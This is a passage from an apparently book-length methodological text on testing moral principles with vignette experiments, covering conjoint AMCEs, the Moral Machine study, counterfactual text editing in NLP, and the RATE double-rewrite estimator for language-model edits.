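Some combinations make no sense, and the designer has to exclude them. Hainmueller and colleagues asked people which of two immigrants they would admit to the United States, and did not allow a research scientist without a college education. Occupation and education were therefore no longer independent, so a simple difference between averages would mix their effects. Analysts can separate them by comparing occupations within each level of education and then averaging the comparisons. Effects that involve an excluded combination cannot be estimated.

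The AMCE also depends on *p*(*t*), which the designer chooses. If intent is present in 90% of the tomato vignettes, the AMCE of harm rises to 58 points, and if it is present in 10%, the AMCE falls to 42. Both figures are correct, but readers need to know the mixture to interpret them. Hainmueller and colleagues warn that researchers could choose weights that push an effect in the direction they want. They recommend weighting all combinations equally unless there is a strong reason not to, such as matching how often they occur in reality. Minimal pairs depend on their base cases in the same way. The effect of harm would be 40 points in pairs about people who forgot and 60 in pairs about people who didn't bother.

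Factorial designs use verdicts efficiently. With 800 judges who each give one verdict, a full design has 400 verdicts with harm and 400 without it, and the same 800 verdicts also split evenly for intent and for reliance. Three separate experiments of equal precision would need 2,400 verdicts. Interactions are harder to measure because they compare four groups of 200. The standard error, a measure of how far an estimate typically strays by chance, is at most about 3.5 percentage points for each AMCE and about 7 for an interaction. Measuring an interaction as precisely as an AMCE therefore takes four times as many verdicts.

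### The Moral Machine

*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) applied this method through a website. Visitors saw a self-driving car whose brakes had failed and chose whether it should stay on course and kill one group or swerve and kill another. The site collected 39.61 million decisions from over 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories.

The dilemmas varied nine attributes. Six described the characters: humans or pets, more or fewer lives, young or old, higher or lower social status, fit or large, and female or male. The other three were whether the car stayed on course or swerved, whether the people at risk were passengers or pedestrians, and whether pedestrians were crossing legally. Each session had 13 dilemmas, two for each of the six character attributes and one that was completely random. The program drew the other three attributes at random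 in every dilemma. Excluding the completely random kind, there were 25,594,686 possible dilemmas.

The largest AMCEs were for sparing humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Preferences for law-abiding pedestrians and people of higher status came next, followed by smaller ones for fit people, women and pedestrians. The weakest preference, at 0.06, was for letting the car stay on course. The AMCE of 0.49 for age means that the young group was 49 percentage points more likely to be spared than the old group. Since one of the two groups always survived, visitors spared the young about 74.5% of the time and the old about 25.5%.

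That figure depends on how the study paired groups. In the main data, a dilemma about age always set a younger group against an older one. An ordinary conjoint experiment draws the opponent at random, so a young group would often face another young group and survive half the time. If half of all opponents were of the same age group, the young would survive in 62.25% of dilemmas (the average of 74.5% and 50%) and the old in 37.75%. The AMCE would be 24.5 points, half as large, with no change in anyone's preferences. Awad and colleagues later added some dilemmas between similar groups but left them out of the main results. They calculated that including them at equal weight would halve the effects of five character attributes and increase those of staying on course, being a pedestrian and crossing legally, so the ranking of the nine attributes depends partly on the design.

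The design also limits which interactions it can measure. Awad and colleagues crossed age with whether the characters were pedestrians or passengers, so they could examine whether the preference for the young was stronger among pedestrians than among passengers. They did not cross the six character attributes with one another. Apart from one random dilemma per session, no visitor had to choose between, say, an old executive and a young homeless person, so the main data contain almost nothing about how people trade youth against status.

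The results also come from a self-selected sample, and Awad and colleagues warn policymakers against treating them as the final word on what societies want. Every dilemma forced a choice between two groups, and Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, argue that this format produced the apparent wish to treat people unequally. When they revised the task so that people could ask for equal treatment, most did. An AMCE of 49 points for age therefore shows that age influenced choices when people had to choose between groups, but it is weak evidence for a principle that young lives matter more.

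### The same measure applied to language models

With AMCEs, researchers can compare human and machine judges one consideration at a time. Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, gave text versions of Moral Machine dilemmas to 75 language-model configurations with 0.27 billion to 1,000 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). A configuration is one version of a model in one mode, so the same model with and without extended reasoning counts twice. Standard models judged 10,000 dilemmas, and reasoning models judged the first 5,000.

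For each configuration, Takemoto estimated the nine AMCEs and calculated their Euclidean distance from the nine human ones. The distance was proportional to model size raised to the power −0.10, so a model ten times larger was about 21% closer to people. Size accounted for half of the variation in the logarithm of the distance (*R*² = 0.50).

Reasoning models were closer still, mainly among small models. Takemoto's fitted coefficients imply that extended reasoning reduces the distance by about 30% at one billion parameters but by only about 9% at 100 billion. Release date added nothing once he accounted for model size, but this is weak evidence about progress in training because 95% of the models came out in 2024 or 2025. He also had to rely on published estimates of size for the commercial models.

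The single distance discards much of what the factorial design measured. A model that differs from people by 0.3 on age and matches them on everything else has the same distance, 0.3, as a model that differs by 0.1 on all nine attributes. Checking a principle about age requires the AMCE for age, which Takemoto publishes for every model. The human benchmark is also an average across a mostly Western set of volunteers, as he acknowledges, so a smaller distance does not mean better moral judgment.

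### Should each judge see one version or many?

Each judge sees one vignette in a between-person design and several in a within-person design. The within-person design needs far fewer judges because a judge's general severity affects all of their ratings and cancels out when those ratings are compared. Suppose that judges rate wrongness from 1 to 7, that their general severity has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, and that each rating also contains random noise with a standard deviation of 1. If harm has the same effect on every judge, 100 judges who rate a vignette both with and without harm measure that effect as precisely as 650 judges who each rate one version.

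Judging several vignettes in a row risks carryover. A judge who has just read about the tomatoes dying may rate the next story by comparison, or may notice that only the ending changes and try to be consistent. Hainmueller and colleagues' first assumption is that carryover doesn't happen, and they suggest checking this by comparing each person's first answer with later ones. If the results differ, researchers can keep only the first answers or give each person a single task. A language model that receives each vignette in a new conversation has no record of the earlier ones, so an experimenter can test the same model on every version without carryover.

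One person's answers also resemble one another. Someone who cares about intent will probably show it in every answer, so 13 answers from one visitor contain less information than 13 answers from 13 visitors. Hainmueller and colleagues therefore compute standard errors that treat each person's answers as a cluster. Without this correction, the estimates look more certain than they are.

### Treating the stories as a sample

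Researchers usually want a conclusion about broken promises in general, so they need to treat their stories, like their judges, as a sample of those they could have used. The psychologists Charles Judd, Jacob Westfall and David Kenny showed in 2012 that the common practice of treating judges as a sample but stories as fixed can produce far too many false findings.

Suppose an experimenter writes ten stories in which someone relied on a promise and ten different stories in which nobody did. Reliance has no effect, but some stories describe worse conduct than others, so the share of judges who say "wrong" varies between stories with a standard deviation of 15 points. The averages of the two sets will then typically differ by about 7 points because of which stories the experimenter wrote. If 1,000 judges read one story each from the first set and another 1,000 read one each from the second,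 an analysis that ignores differences between stories will call any gap above about 4.4 points significant. It will report an effect of reliance more than half the time, instead of the intended 5%. With ten times as many judges, the false alarms rise to about 84%, because more judges lower the threshold for significance but don't reduce the differences between stories.

A well-known 2001 finding about moral dilemmas, by Joshua Greene and colleagues, had a related weakness. They compared "personal" dilemmas, such as pushing a man off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley, with "impersonal" ones, such as diverting the trolley with a switch. People who approved of the harmful act in personal dilemmas took longer to answer than people who disapproved. Greene and colleagues thought those who approved first had to overcome an emotional reaction.

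McGuire, Langdon and colleagues (2009), in *A reanalysis of the personal/impersonal distinction in moral psychology research*, examined the dilemmas individually. Almost everyone quickly rejected the acts described in a few of the personal dilemmas. These dilemmas added many fast disapprovals to the average and hardly any approvals, so approval looked slow across personal dilemmas as a group. Without them, the pattern disappeared. Greene (2009), in *Dual-Process Morality and the Personal/Impersonal Distinction*, accepted that this overturned his interpretation of the original response times. He maintained that other evidence supported his wider theory, in which automatic emotional responses drive some moral judgments and deliberate reasoning drives others. He also maintained that his critics had confused this theory with the personal/impersonal distinction.

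Factorial templates and minimal pairs remove much of this problem because the same story appears with and without the feature. But the size of the effect can still vary between stories. Harm may add 70 points in a story about a missed operation and 20 in one about tomatoes. If the effect varies between stories with a standard deviation of 20 points, an experiment with five stories has a standard error of about 9 points, however many judges it recruits. The usual remedy is a statistical model that treats both judges and stories as random samples, which requires a reasonable number of stories. An experimenter can collect thousands of verdicts from language models in an afternoon, so the number of stories is often the main limit on what the experiment can establish.

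### Averages over a divided population

Averaging can also hide disagreement among judges. Suppose that reliance makes 60% of judges 10 points more lenient and 40% of judges 40 points harsher. The AMCE is 0.4 × 40 − 0.6 × 10 = +10 points, which suggests that people judge a broken promise more harshly when someone relied on it, but only a minority do. If reliance instead made half the judges 30 points harsher and half 30 points more lenient, the AMCE would be zero even though reliance affected everyone.

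Abramson, Kocak and Magazinnik (2022), in *What Do We Learn about Voter Preferences from Conjoint Experiments?*, made this objection to political scientists who read AMCEs as majority preferences. They showed that a correct estimate can point in the opposite direction from what most people prefer, even if every respondent is consistent.

Defenders of the AMCE reply that any average effect has this property, including the average effect of a drug, and that strength of preference ought to count. For example, most voters are right-handed and might slightly prefer a right-handed candidate if two candidates were otherwise identical. Counting how many voters have each preference would make handedness look decisive, even though it would hardly ever change a vote and its AMCE would be close to zero. In elections, the AMCE measures the change in a candidate's expected vote share, which is what most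 election researchers want to know.

An AMCE can show whether a consideration changes the overall share of "wrong" verdicts, such as the share in a data set from which a model induced its principles. It cannot support a principle about what most people think. That would require estimating what share of people respond in each direction, which takes many answers from each person, and a typical conjoint experiment collects too few.

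Researchers can look for divisions by calculating separate AMCEs for different groups, if they record people's characteristics before showing them the vignettes. Among the 492,921 Moral Machine visitors who completed a survey about themselves, Awad and colleagues found no division by age, sex, income, education, politics or religion that reversed any of the nine preferences. Women favoured sparing women more strongly than men did, but both favoured it. Countries differed more, with a much weaker preference for sparing the young in a cluster of mostly Asian and Islamic countries, and a weaker preference for humans over pets in a cluster of Latin American and French-influenced ones. This method can find divisions only along the characteristics that researchers record. Caughey, Katsumata and Yamamoto (2021), in *Item Response Theory for Conjoint Survey Experiments*, consider the standard AMCE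 analysis poorly suited to studying differences between respondents, and offer a statistical model that estimates those differences from the pattern of each person's answers.

### Which other features the vignette mentions

A feature's effect can also change when the vignette mentions more or fewer features. *Generalization Issues in Conjoint Experiment* (Fu and Li, 2025) explains this by attention. In its model, a person's evaluation of an option is a weighted sum of the option's features, and the weights add up to one. If a vignette mentions only reliance and harm and the reader weighs them equally, each has a weight of one half. With six more features, all weighed equally, each would have a weight of one eighth. An experiment that mentions few features will therefore tend to exaggerate the effect of each one.

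In Fu and Li's model, an attribute that stands out in one context may draw weight away from another attribute. Unequal weights can shrink an effect, change which attribute matters most, or even reverse an effect's direction. Fu and Li tested the model on data from earlier conjoint experiments and on new experiments with preregistered hypotheses. As the model predicted, effects became smaller and sometimes reversed when the number of attributes grew. They also cite a study in which voters punished corrupt candidates in a survey experiment but did nothing when they received the same information about their own mayor.

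How serious this is depends on the principle. Fu and Li point out that a test of theory often needs only the correct direction of an effect, and that an exaggerated effect can even help a small experiment to detect it. If the principle is only that reliance counts against an act, it can survive a large drop in the effect's size, but not a reversal. A principle that ranks reliance above harm is more vulnerable, because the ranking may hold only for vignettes that mention just those two features. An experimenter can check by repeating the test with longer vignettes that contain as many details as the cases from which the model induced the principle. In the tomato story, the experimenter might add how long Ana and her neighbour have been friends, whether Ana apologised and what else she had to do that week, and vary those details at random too.

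## What do counterfactual tests from natural-language processing add?

Experimenters who use a factorial template control every feature because they write the story themselves. But a model usually induces its principles from texts other people wrote, such as forum posts, and testing a principle on those texts means editing them. Researchers in natural-language processing (NLP) have edited many thousands of texts to learn which features their models respond to.

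### Editing a text until its label changes

Much of this work concerns classifiers, models that sort texts into categories. A classifier trained on film reviews may treat the word "horror" as a sign of a bad review because the horror films in its training data happened to get worse reviews. To break such associations, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, paid online workers to rewrite film reviews so that the opposite label applied, while keeping them coherent and making no unnecessary changes. One edit turned "3 stars out of 10" into "8 stars out of 10". The combined original and edited texts are called counterfactually augmented data. An edited horror review still contains the word "horror" but now praises the film, so the word no longer predicts the label in the combined data.

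A simple linear classifier trained on about 1,700 original reviews got 80.0% of the original test reviews right but only 51.0% of the edited ones, which is no better than guessing. After training on both kinds, it scored 83.7% on originals and 87.3% on edits. BERT, an early language model, trained on originals alone, fell only from 87.4% on originals to 82.2% on edits. But on a second task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, its accuracy fell from 72.2% to 39.7% when workers had edited the first sentence.

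When two workers edited the same review, the positions they changed overlapped by only 25.5% on average, so there are usually many ways to reverse a label. The edits also left traces that let BERT learn to tell edited reviews from originals 77.3% of the time, where chance is 50%. Both findings matter for anyone who wants to edit moral cases.

The workers do seem to have changed the parts that mattered. In *Explaining the Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues (2020) put random words in place of the passages that people had identified as deciding the sentiment. A linear classifier's accuracy fell by about 11 points on film reviews and by 28.7 points on Yelp reviews of local businesses. Replacing the rest of the text instead lowered accuracy by about 10 points on film reviews but raised it by 1.5 points on Yelp.

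Contrast sets use similar edits for testing instead of training. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) describe all possible texts as a space divided into regions by correct label. A contrast set is a small group of texts close to one test item, most of them just across a boundary, where the correct label is different. A model is consistent on the set if it labels every text correctly, including the original.

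Experts wrote contrast sets for ten data sets, and models did worse on all ten. A film-review classifier's score fell from 93.8% to 84.2%, and a reading-comprehension model's fell from 79.9 to 54.2. A model for analysing grammar was consistent on only 17.3% of its sets. Its task was to decide which word a phrase belongs to. For example, "with" belongs to "talks" in "demanded talks with local US commanders" but to "demanded" in "demanded talks with great urgency". The model mostly gave the same answer whatever followed "with". The researchers also tested themselves on four of the data sets, and their scores fell by between 0.4 and 6.8 points, so the edited texts were not much harder.

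Contrast sets need a correct label for every text, and many moral cases do not have one. An experimenter can still compare a judge's verdicts with each other, as in the earlier counts of flips. Gardner and colleagues warn that a contrast set has only negative predictive power, because a model that passes may still fail on nearby texts that nobody wrote. Similarly, an induced principle that survives fifty pairs may still fail on others. They also advise against watching a model's answers while writing the edits, since the edits then become tailored to that model's quirks. An experimenter who adjusts a vignette until the verdict flips has the same problem.

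### Editing one named concept

An instruction to reverse a label leaves the editor to decide what to change. Suppose people judge that Ana was wrong to neglect the tomatoes, and three editors must each change the story so that the verdict becomes "not wrong". One lets the plants survive, another has Ana fall ill, and the third has the neighbour release her from the promise. All three edits succeed because each editor had to keep revising until the verdict changed. The flip rate is therefore 100% by design, so it cannot show how often any one of these features matters.

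These edits show what the editors think matters, so they are a good source of candidate principles. Testing a principle requires the reverse procedure, in which the experimenter chooses in advance which feature to edit and then observes whether the verdict changes.

The same distinction applies when a language model writes the edits. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) examines edits meant mainly to change a classifier's prediction while preserving as much of the text as possible. One of its measures is the share of an edit's changes that fall on words people had marked as evidence. But an edit that removes harm, intent and reliance together could score well on this measure without showing which of them changed the prediction.

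Contrast sets fall between the two kinds of edit. The people who write them usually mean to change the label, but they can also record which feature each edit altered. On a task about the order of events, Gardner and colleagues' model was right on 66.5% of edits that changed the order in which the text mentioned the events and 60.0% of edits that changed words such as "before".

Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022), in *CEBaB*, had people edit real restaurant reviews by changing one concept at a time, either food, service, ambiance or noise. Each worker received a review and a goal, such as making the food bad or removing any mention of it, and had to keep everything else the same. The workers turned 2,299 reviews into 15,089 texts. Five people then labelled each text on every concept, and five gave it an overall rating from one to five stars. In 99% of edits, most labellers gave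 the concept the value the editor had aimed for.

The two texts in each resulting pair come from the same review and differ in their label for only one concept. A test of a principle needs the same kind of data, with verdicts in place of stars. The table gives the average change in stars and the change in the rating predicted by a BERT classifier trained on the reviews.

| Concept | People: bad to good | People: good to not mentioned | Classifier: bad to good |
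|---|---|---|---|
| Food | +1.84 | −1.02 | +1.90 |
| Service | +0.98 | −0.53 | +1.42 |
| Ambiance | +0.93 | −0.50 | +1.27 |
| Noise | +0.72 | −0.47 | +0.75 |

The classifier ranks the four concepts in the same order as people do, but it gives service almost 50% more weight than they do. Comparing overall accuracy would not have identified that difference.

The two columns for people also show that an effect depends on what the edit replaces the feature with. Praise for the food adds 1.84 stars compared with a complaint, but 1.02 compared with not mentioning the food. A moral vignette can likewise state that nobody was counting on a promise or not mention whether anyone was, so an experimenter should report which comparison the pairs make.

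Changing a single concept can require a lot of rewriting. The normalised edit distance, where 0 means that two texts are identical, peaked around 0.28 and again around 0.77. The labellers checked that the other three concepts had stayed the same, but the concept labels do not cover tone, length or anything else the rewriting may have changed.

Abraham and colleagues collected these data to evaluate methods for explaining a model's predictions. They compared the effect each method predicted with the actual change in the classifier's output. A simple baseline matched or beat almost all the methods. It found a different review with the same labels as the edited version and used that review's score in place of the edited one's. So when an experimenter cannot edit a moral case cleanly, a real case matched on the recorded features is a reasonable fallback, though it leaves unrecorded confounders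 in place.

### What happens to causes that nobody edits

If editors always reverse labels by changing the same feature, a model trained on their edits learns to treat the other causes as irrelevant. Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, give the example of a scene in which children are eating pizza. The sentence "The two children near the lady are eating something" is true of the scene, and an editor makes it false by changing "eating" to "drinking". A model trained on many such pairs learns to rely on the verb and misses the error when somebody changes "two" to "three".

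Suppose, for example, that judges call 100 cases wrong and 100 not wrong. Harm and intent affect their verdicts, but swearing does not. Swearing appears in the cases exactly as often as intent. Editors then reverse every verdict by adding or removing harm and changing nothing else.

| Cases that include intent | "Wrong" | "Not wrong" |
|---|---|---|
| Originals | 80 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Edited versions | 20 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
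| Both together | 100 of 200 | 100 of 200 |

Each edited version keeps the original's intent but has the opposite verdict, so intent is equally common under both verdicts. The same is true of swearing. A linear model that adds up a weight for each feature will therefore give all the weight to harm and none to intent or swearing. The edits correctly stop the model from relying on swearing, but they also stop it from relying on intent, which is a real cause of the verdicts.

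For a model with normally distributed features, Joshi and He proved that if editors change every causal feature, the fitted model gives no weight to the spurious ones. This is the benefit Kaushik and colleagues were seeking. If editors change only some causal features, the fitted model also gives no weight to the causal features they left unchanged. It can then perform worse than a model trained on unedited data if the edited features carry too small a share of the causal signal.

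Their experiments showed the same pattern. They sorted edits of sentence pairs into types, such as inserting words, replacing single words and adding a negation, and trained models on one type at a time. A model trained on insertions scored 79.3% on new insertions, compared with 74.9% for a model trained on the same number of ordinary examples. But it scored lower than the ordinary model on replaced words (67.8% compared with 75.2%) and on negations (55.0% compared with 69.3%). With the number of examples fixed, accuracy on a different data set rose as the researchers included more types of edit. The workers' habits also strengthened a known false cue, because sentences containing "not" or "no" were even more likely to carry the label "contradiction" after editing.

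This affects moral principles in two ways. A language model that reads cases in which the editors changed only harm may induce a principle about harm and miss intent. And an experimenter who has edited only harm has not tested intent, however large the effect of harm.

Some researchers have tried to get more varied edits. In *CORE* (2022), human editors relied less on easy devices such as negation and antonyms when they were shown relevant sentences retrieved from other texts. Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022), in *NeuroCounterfactuals*, argue that minimal edits often produce unnatural sentences, and let a language model rewrite more freely around the original's main concepts. Their method improved sentiment classifiers, on some data sets more than human edits did. However, one of their rewrites turned a complaint about a *Wuthering Heights* film into praise that mentions the director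 Jean Renoir, whom the original never named. Such additions matter little for training a sentiment classifier, but in a test of one principle each would be an off-target change (an unintended difference between the two versions).

### Language models as editors

Human editing is slow and expensive. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton's workers took about five minutes to edit each film review, and the whole study cost $10,778. A few years later, researchers at the University of Chicago paid about $60 to have the language model GPT-4o rewrite 25,000 film reviews twice each. At that price, an experimenter can edit every case in a collection instead of a small sample.

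*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) reproduces many of its GPT-4o rewrites, which show what can go wrong. GPT-4o was told to change only one attribute, but it nearly always corrected typing errors as well. When the text was a question, it often answered the question instead of rewriting it. In one text, a chatbot said that it didn't understand "task rabbit" and asked for clarification. Asked to make the reply more positive, GPT-4o explained what the Task Rabbit service does, which changed the content rather than just the tone. Some attributes did not apply to the text at all. After two rewrites, a neutral question about folding clothes became one about whether the clothes should be "annoyingly the same size".

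Limits on the size of an edit do not prevent such errors. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva told their editing model to alter no more than 10% of the text, and to leave alone relationships, intentions, outcomes and anything else that could affect a moral judgment. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) shows that a much smaller edit can change the whole case. In one scenario, someone cuts off a local elder's beard "to shame him", and changing one letter makes the purpose "to shave him". In another, a person always pays off debts before buying things for themselves. Changing the last words to "food for their children" lowered the average human rating of the person's morality from 2.56 to −0.32, but barely moved the rating from GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model (3.70 to 3.81). A model that checks edits may therefore also miss changes that people notice.

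Recent procedures include more checks. In *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026), the editing model must leave even awkward phrasing untouched, and it may declare an edit impossible. A separate model that sees only the input text, the rewrite and the target then judges each rewrite. A rewrite that fails gets one correction, and the researchers discard it if it fails again. These checks should catch many of the errors above, though raters who don't know the target are still a better guard against changes that nobody anticipated. Discarding failures also narrows the result. If a model can remove reliance from stories about strangers but not from stories about families, the surviving pairs measure the effect of reliance only among strangers.

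Agreement with human editors is weaker evidence of quality than it appears. *LIBERTy* (2026) points out that language models do well on CEBaB because they edit as people do, by making small changes to the words. *LIBERTy* instead generates texts from a causal process it specifies, which shows how each text would have read if one concept had been different. Explanations based on model-written edits did poorly against this standard because the edits followed the model's guesses about the process.

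This finding is less of a problem for a test of whether reliance counts in its own right, because such a test holds harm fixed even where harm would have changed in reality. It matters more for an experiment measuring the total effect of reliance, including any effect through harm.

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) describes a training method that allows for edits that sometimes change other attributes along with the target. The method is for reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training as a stand-in for human preferences. A language model improves or worsens one attribute of an answer, such as its factual accuracy, and the reward model learns to prefer the better version. The researchers also attach pairs of this kind to unrelated questions and label them ties. Since neither answer is relevant to the new question, the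 reward model learns to ignore leftover differences such as length. The method raised accuracy on a standard benchmark by up to 5.4%. An experimenter could adapt the idea to moral pairs by asking the judge an unrelated question about both versions, such as which is better written. A clear difference in the answers would suggest that the edit had changed more than the moral consideration.

### Rewriting twice

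RATE (Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimators) is Reber and colleagues' method for correcting the errors that remain. They developed it to measure how much a reward model responds to an attribute such as length or positive sentiment. It could also measure how much a judge's wrongness rating responds to harm. In the formulas, *R*(*y*) is the score of text *y*, Re(*y*, 1) is a rewrite of *y* that has the attribute, and Re(*y*, 0) is a rewrite that lacks it.

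The naive comparison subtracts the average score of texts without the attribute from the average score of texts with it. The difference combines the attribute's effect with the effects of everything that accompanies it, as the 48-point gap for reliance did in the hundred broken promises.

A single rewrite compares each original with an edited version of itself:

- If the original has the attribute, the effect is *R*(*y*) − *R*(Re(*y*, 0)).
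- If the original lacks it, the effect is *R*(Re(*y*, 1)) − *R*(*y*).

This removes the differences between one text and another, but it compares human prose with a model's prose. If the model also corrects typing errors, the result includes the effect of those corrections.

RATE therefore asks the model to rewrite its own rewrite so as to undo the change, and compares the two rewrites. The original drops out of the calculation:

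- If the original has the attribute, the effect is *R*(Re(Re(*y*, 0), 1)) − *R*(Re(*y*, 0)).
- If the original lacks it, the effect is *R*(Re(*y*, 1)) − *R*(Re(Re(*y*, 1), 0)).

Averaging the first formula gives the effect among texts that have the attribute, and averaging the second gives the effect among those that lack it. The overall effect is the average of the two, weighted by the number of texts of each kind.

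Suppose a judge rates wrongness from 0 to 100. The original story includes harm and scores 70. A language model removes the harm, and the new version scores 45. The model then restores the harm, and the second rewrite scores 62.

| Version | Harm | Written by | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Yes | A person | 70 |
| First rewrite | No | The model | 45 |
| Second rewrite | Yes | The model | 62 |

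The single rewrite gives an estimated harm effect of 70 − 45 = 25 points, while RATE gives 62 − 45 = 17. The other 8 points, the difference between the two versions that include harm, came from the rewriting. For example, the model may have made an angry narrator's story calmer.

Reber and colleagues' proof depends on two assumptions. The researchers divide the features of a text into the target attribute *W*, the features *Z* that rewriting never changes, and the features *ξ* that it may change by accident.

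1. The accidental changes do not depend on the direction of the rewrite. A model that removes harm must be as likely to calm the tone as one that adds harm.
2. The accidental changes add to the score without interacting with anything else. The score is then a sum of two parts, *A*(*W*, *Z*) + *B*(*ξ*).

Under these assumptions, the first rewrite scores *A*(0, *Z*) + *B*(*ξ*′) and the second scores *A*(1, *Z*) + *B*(*ξ*″), where *ξ*′ and *ξ*″ are the accidental features after one and two rewrites. Since *ξ*′ and *ξ*″ come from the same distribution, the *B* terms cancel on average when we subtract the first score from the second, leaving *A*(1, *Z*) − *A*(0, *Z*), the effect of the attribute.

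By the theorem, RATE's estimates are then unbiased, and their typical error shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of texts. The theorem also requires bounded scores, independently sampled texts, and a population that includes texts with and without the attribute. It applies to averages, so the 17 points in the example are a noisy estimate from one story. Reber and colleagues present the assumptions as sufficient conditions, which show that imperfect rewrites can in principle yield a correct estimate of the effect.

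A careful minimal-pair test already edits in both directions, which solves part of the problem without a second rewrite. Suppose another story begins without harm and scores 50. The rewrite that adds harm scores 59 instead of 67, because the model again makes the story calmer, which lowers the score by 8 points. The single rewrite gives an estimated effect of 25 points for the first story and 9 for the second. The average is 17, the same as RATE's answer.

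This works only because both originals were equally angry. If the harmless story had been as calm as the model's own prose, it would have scored 42, and the estimate from its single rewrite would have been 59 − 42 = 17. The average would then be 21, which is 4 points too high. People probably write more angrily about harmful events, so editing in both directions is unlikely to be enough for real posts.

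### How well the double rewrite works

Reber and colleagues first tested RATE on a question whose answer they knew. They asked whether a reward model preferred film reviews that began with a vowel, which it had no reason to do, and added typing errors only to those reviews. One such review, with errors in 30% of its words, scored −7.6. GPT-4o changed the opening word and also corrected the errors, which raised the score to −5.6. A second rewrite restored the opening vowel but not the errors, and also scored −5.6. The single-rewrite estimate, which compares the original with the first rewrite, is therefore −2.0 for this review. RATE compares the two rewrites and gives zero. Across all the reviews, the naive and single-rewrite estimates became more negative as the researchers added more errors, while RATE's stayed near zero.

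In a second test, they used a sentiment classifier in place of the reward model and measured the effect of review length, which should also be close to zero. Across 11 samples, the share of positive reviews that were long rose from half to all. The naive estimate followed this change closely. The single-rewrite estimate stayed near zero but drifted downwards, and the RATE estimate did not change.

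In a third test, they measured the effect of helpfulness, which should be positive, while making helpful answers increasingly complex. The naive estimate grew as helpfulness and complexity overlapped more. The estimates from both rewriting methods stayed nearly constant, and RATE's varied less.

Reber and colleagues then examined several leading reward models. The naive method gave much larger effects of length, complexity and helpfulness than RATE did, and smaller effects of sentiment. Many researchers believe that reward models favour long answers, but they suggest that this apparent bias may be mainly an artefact of naive comparisons. One of the models had been designed partly to remove the bias, but by RATE's estimate it improved less than it seemed to, and it may have begun to penalise complexity.

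In *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments*, Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026) vary the text by adjusting a language model's internal features, then statistically correct the effect estimate for other content that varies with the target.

*Compared to What?* (2026) formalises the comparison with placebo edits, and treats an effect as unproven if harmless rewording changes a model's outputs by a similar amount. RATE also estimates the size of the effect after removing the changes caused by rewriting itself. An experimenter needs this estimate to compare one consideration with another.

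### Where the assumptions fail for moral cases

The tests of RATE covered reward models and a sentiment classifier but no moral verdicts. Both assumptions are harder to satisfy for moral cases than for a text's opening letters or typing errors.

The direction of the rewrite will often matter, because a language model that adds harm to a story may also add remorse or an apology, which it has no reason to do when it removes harm. If, in the example, the model restores the harm and also has the culprit apologise, lowering the score from 62 to 57, RATE would give 12 points instead of 17. Using more stories would not reduce this error if the model added an apology every time it added harm.

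The second rewrite also has to restore a harm that is no longer in the text. If the original friend missed her sister's wedding, the first rewrite has her arrive on time. The model that restores the harm is given only this version and may have her miss a dinner instead. The second rewrite could then score 62 because its harm is milder. In that case the milder harm would explain the 8-point drop from the original, and the single rewrite's 25 would be the better estimate. A change of tone could produce the same three scores, so raters should also compare how serious the harm is in the original and in the second rewrite.

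In a placebo rewrite, the model rephrases the original and keeps its harm, so nothing has to be restored. But a model told to change nothing important may barely change the text, and would then introduce fewer errors than when it removes the harm.

Interactions between considerations violate the second assumption. In the tomato example, harm raised the share of "wrong" verdicts from 30% to 90% when Ana had decided not to bother, an effect of 60 points. Suppose the model also softens the story when it removes the harm, so that Ana forgot, and the share falls to 10%. The second rewrite restores the dead plants but still says that Ana forgot, and the share rises to 50%. Comparing the original with the first rewrite gives 90 − 10 = 80 points, which is too high. RATE compares the two rewrites and gives 50 − 10 = 40, which is too low. Forty points is the correct effect of harm when Ana forgets,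 but in the original story she decided not to bother.

The ends of a rating scale can also create an interaction. If the versions with harm already score close to 100, an angry tone can add almost nothing to them, but it can still add several points to the versions without harm.

Experimenters can partly check the assumptions by adapting Reber and colleagues' second test. They can draw several samples from the same base cases and vary how often harm goes with an angry tone, from half of the cases in one sample to nearly all in another. If the assumptions hold, the estimated effect of harm should be the same in every sample, so a changing estimate would mean that the errors are not cancelling. A constant estimate is weaker evidence, because an apology that the model adds to every harmful version would lower all the estimates equally.

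## Does an edit to one feature change what readers assume about the rest of the case?

Even when the wording of two vignettes differs only in the intended feature, readers can still assume other differences between the cases. A vignette leaves most details unstated, and readers infer them from what it does state. A reader who learns that a man broke his neighbour's window on purpose may also picture an old feud, a brick and a large repair bill. If that reader judges him more harshly than someone who thinks it was an accident, the assumed feud and bill may have affected the verdict as much as the intention did.

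Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, set out the condition that would rule this out. Information equivalence holds when an edit changes readers' beliefs about the intended feature and about nothing else in the case. Let *Z* be the version a reader gets (1 with the feature, 0 without), *D* the reader's belief about the feature, *B* the reader's beliefs about the background, and *Y* the verdict. For every reader *i*, the condition is

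*Bᵢ*(*Z* = 1) = *Bᵢ*(*Z* = 0)

Assigning the versions at random ensures that any systematic difference in verdicts comes from *Z*, but not that *Z* worked through *D*. If part of the effect ran through *B*, the measured difference can be larger or smaller than the feature's own effect, or opposite in sign. Dafoe and colleagues reviewed scenario-based survey experiments in political science and found any sign that the researchers were aware of this problem in only 14% of them.

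### Calling a country a democracy

Democracies rarely fight each other, and the political scientists Michael Tomz and Jessica Weeks tested whether public opinion is part of the reason. They asked readers whether they would support attacking a country that was developing nuclear weapons. Some readers were told the country was a democracy, and others were told it was not. But someone who reads "democracy" may picture a rich European ally and be reluctant to attack for that reason.

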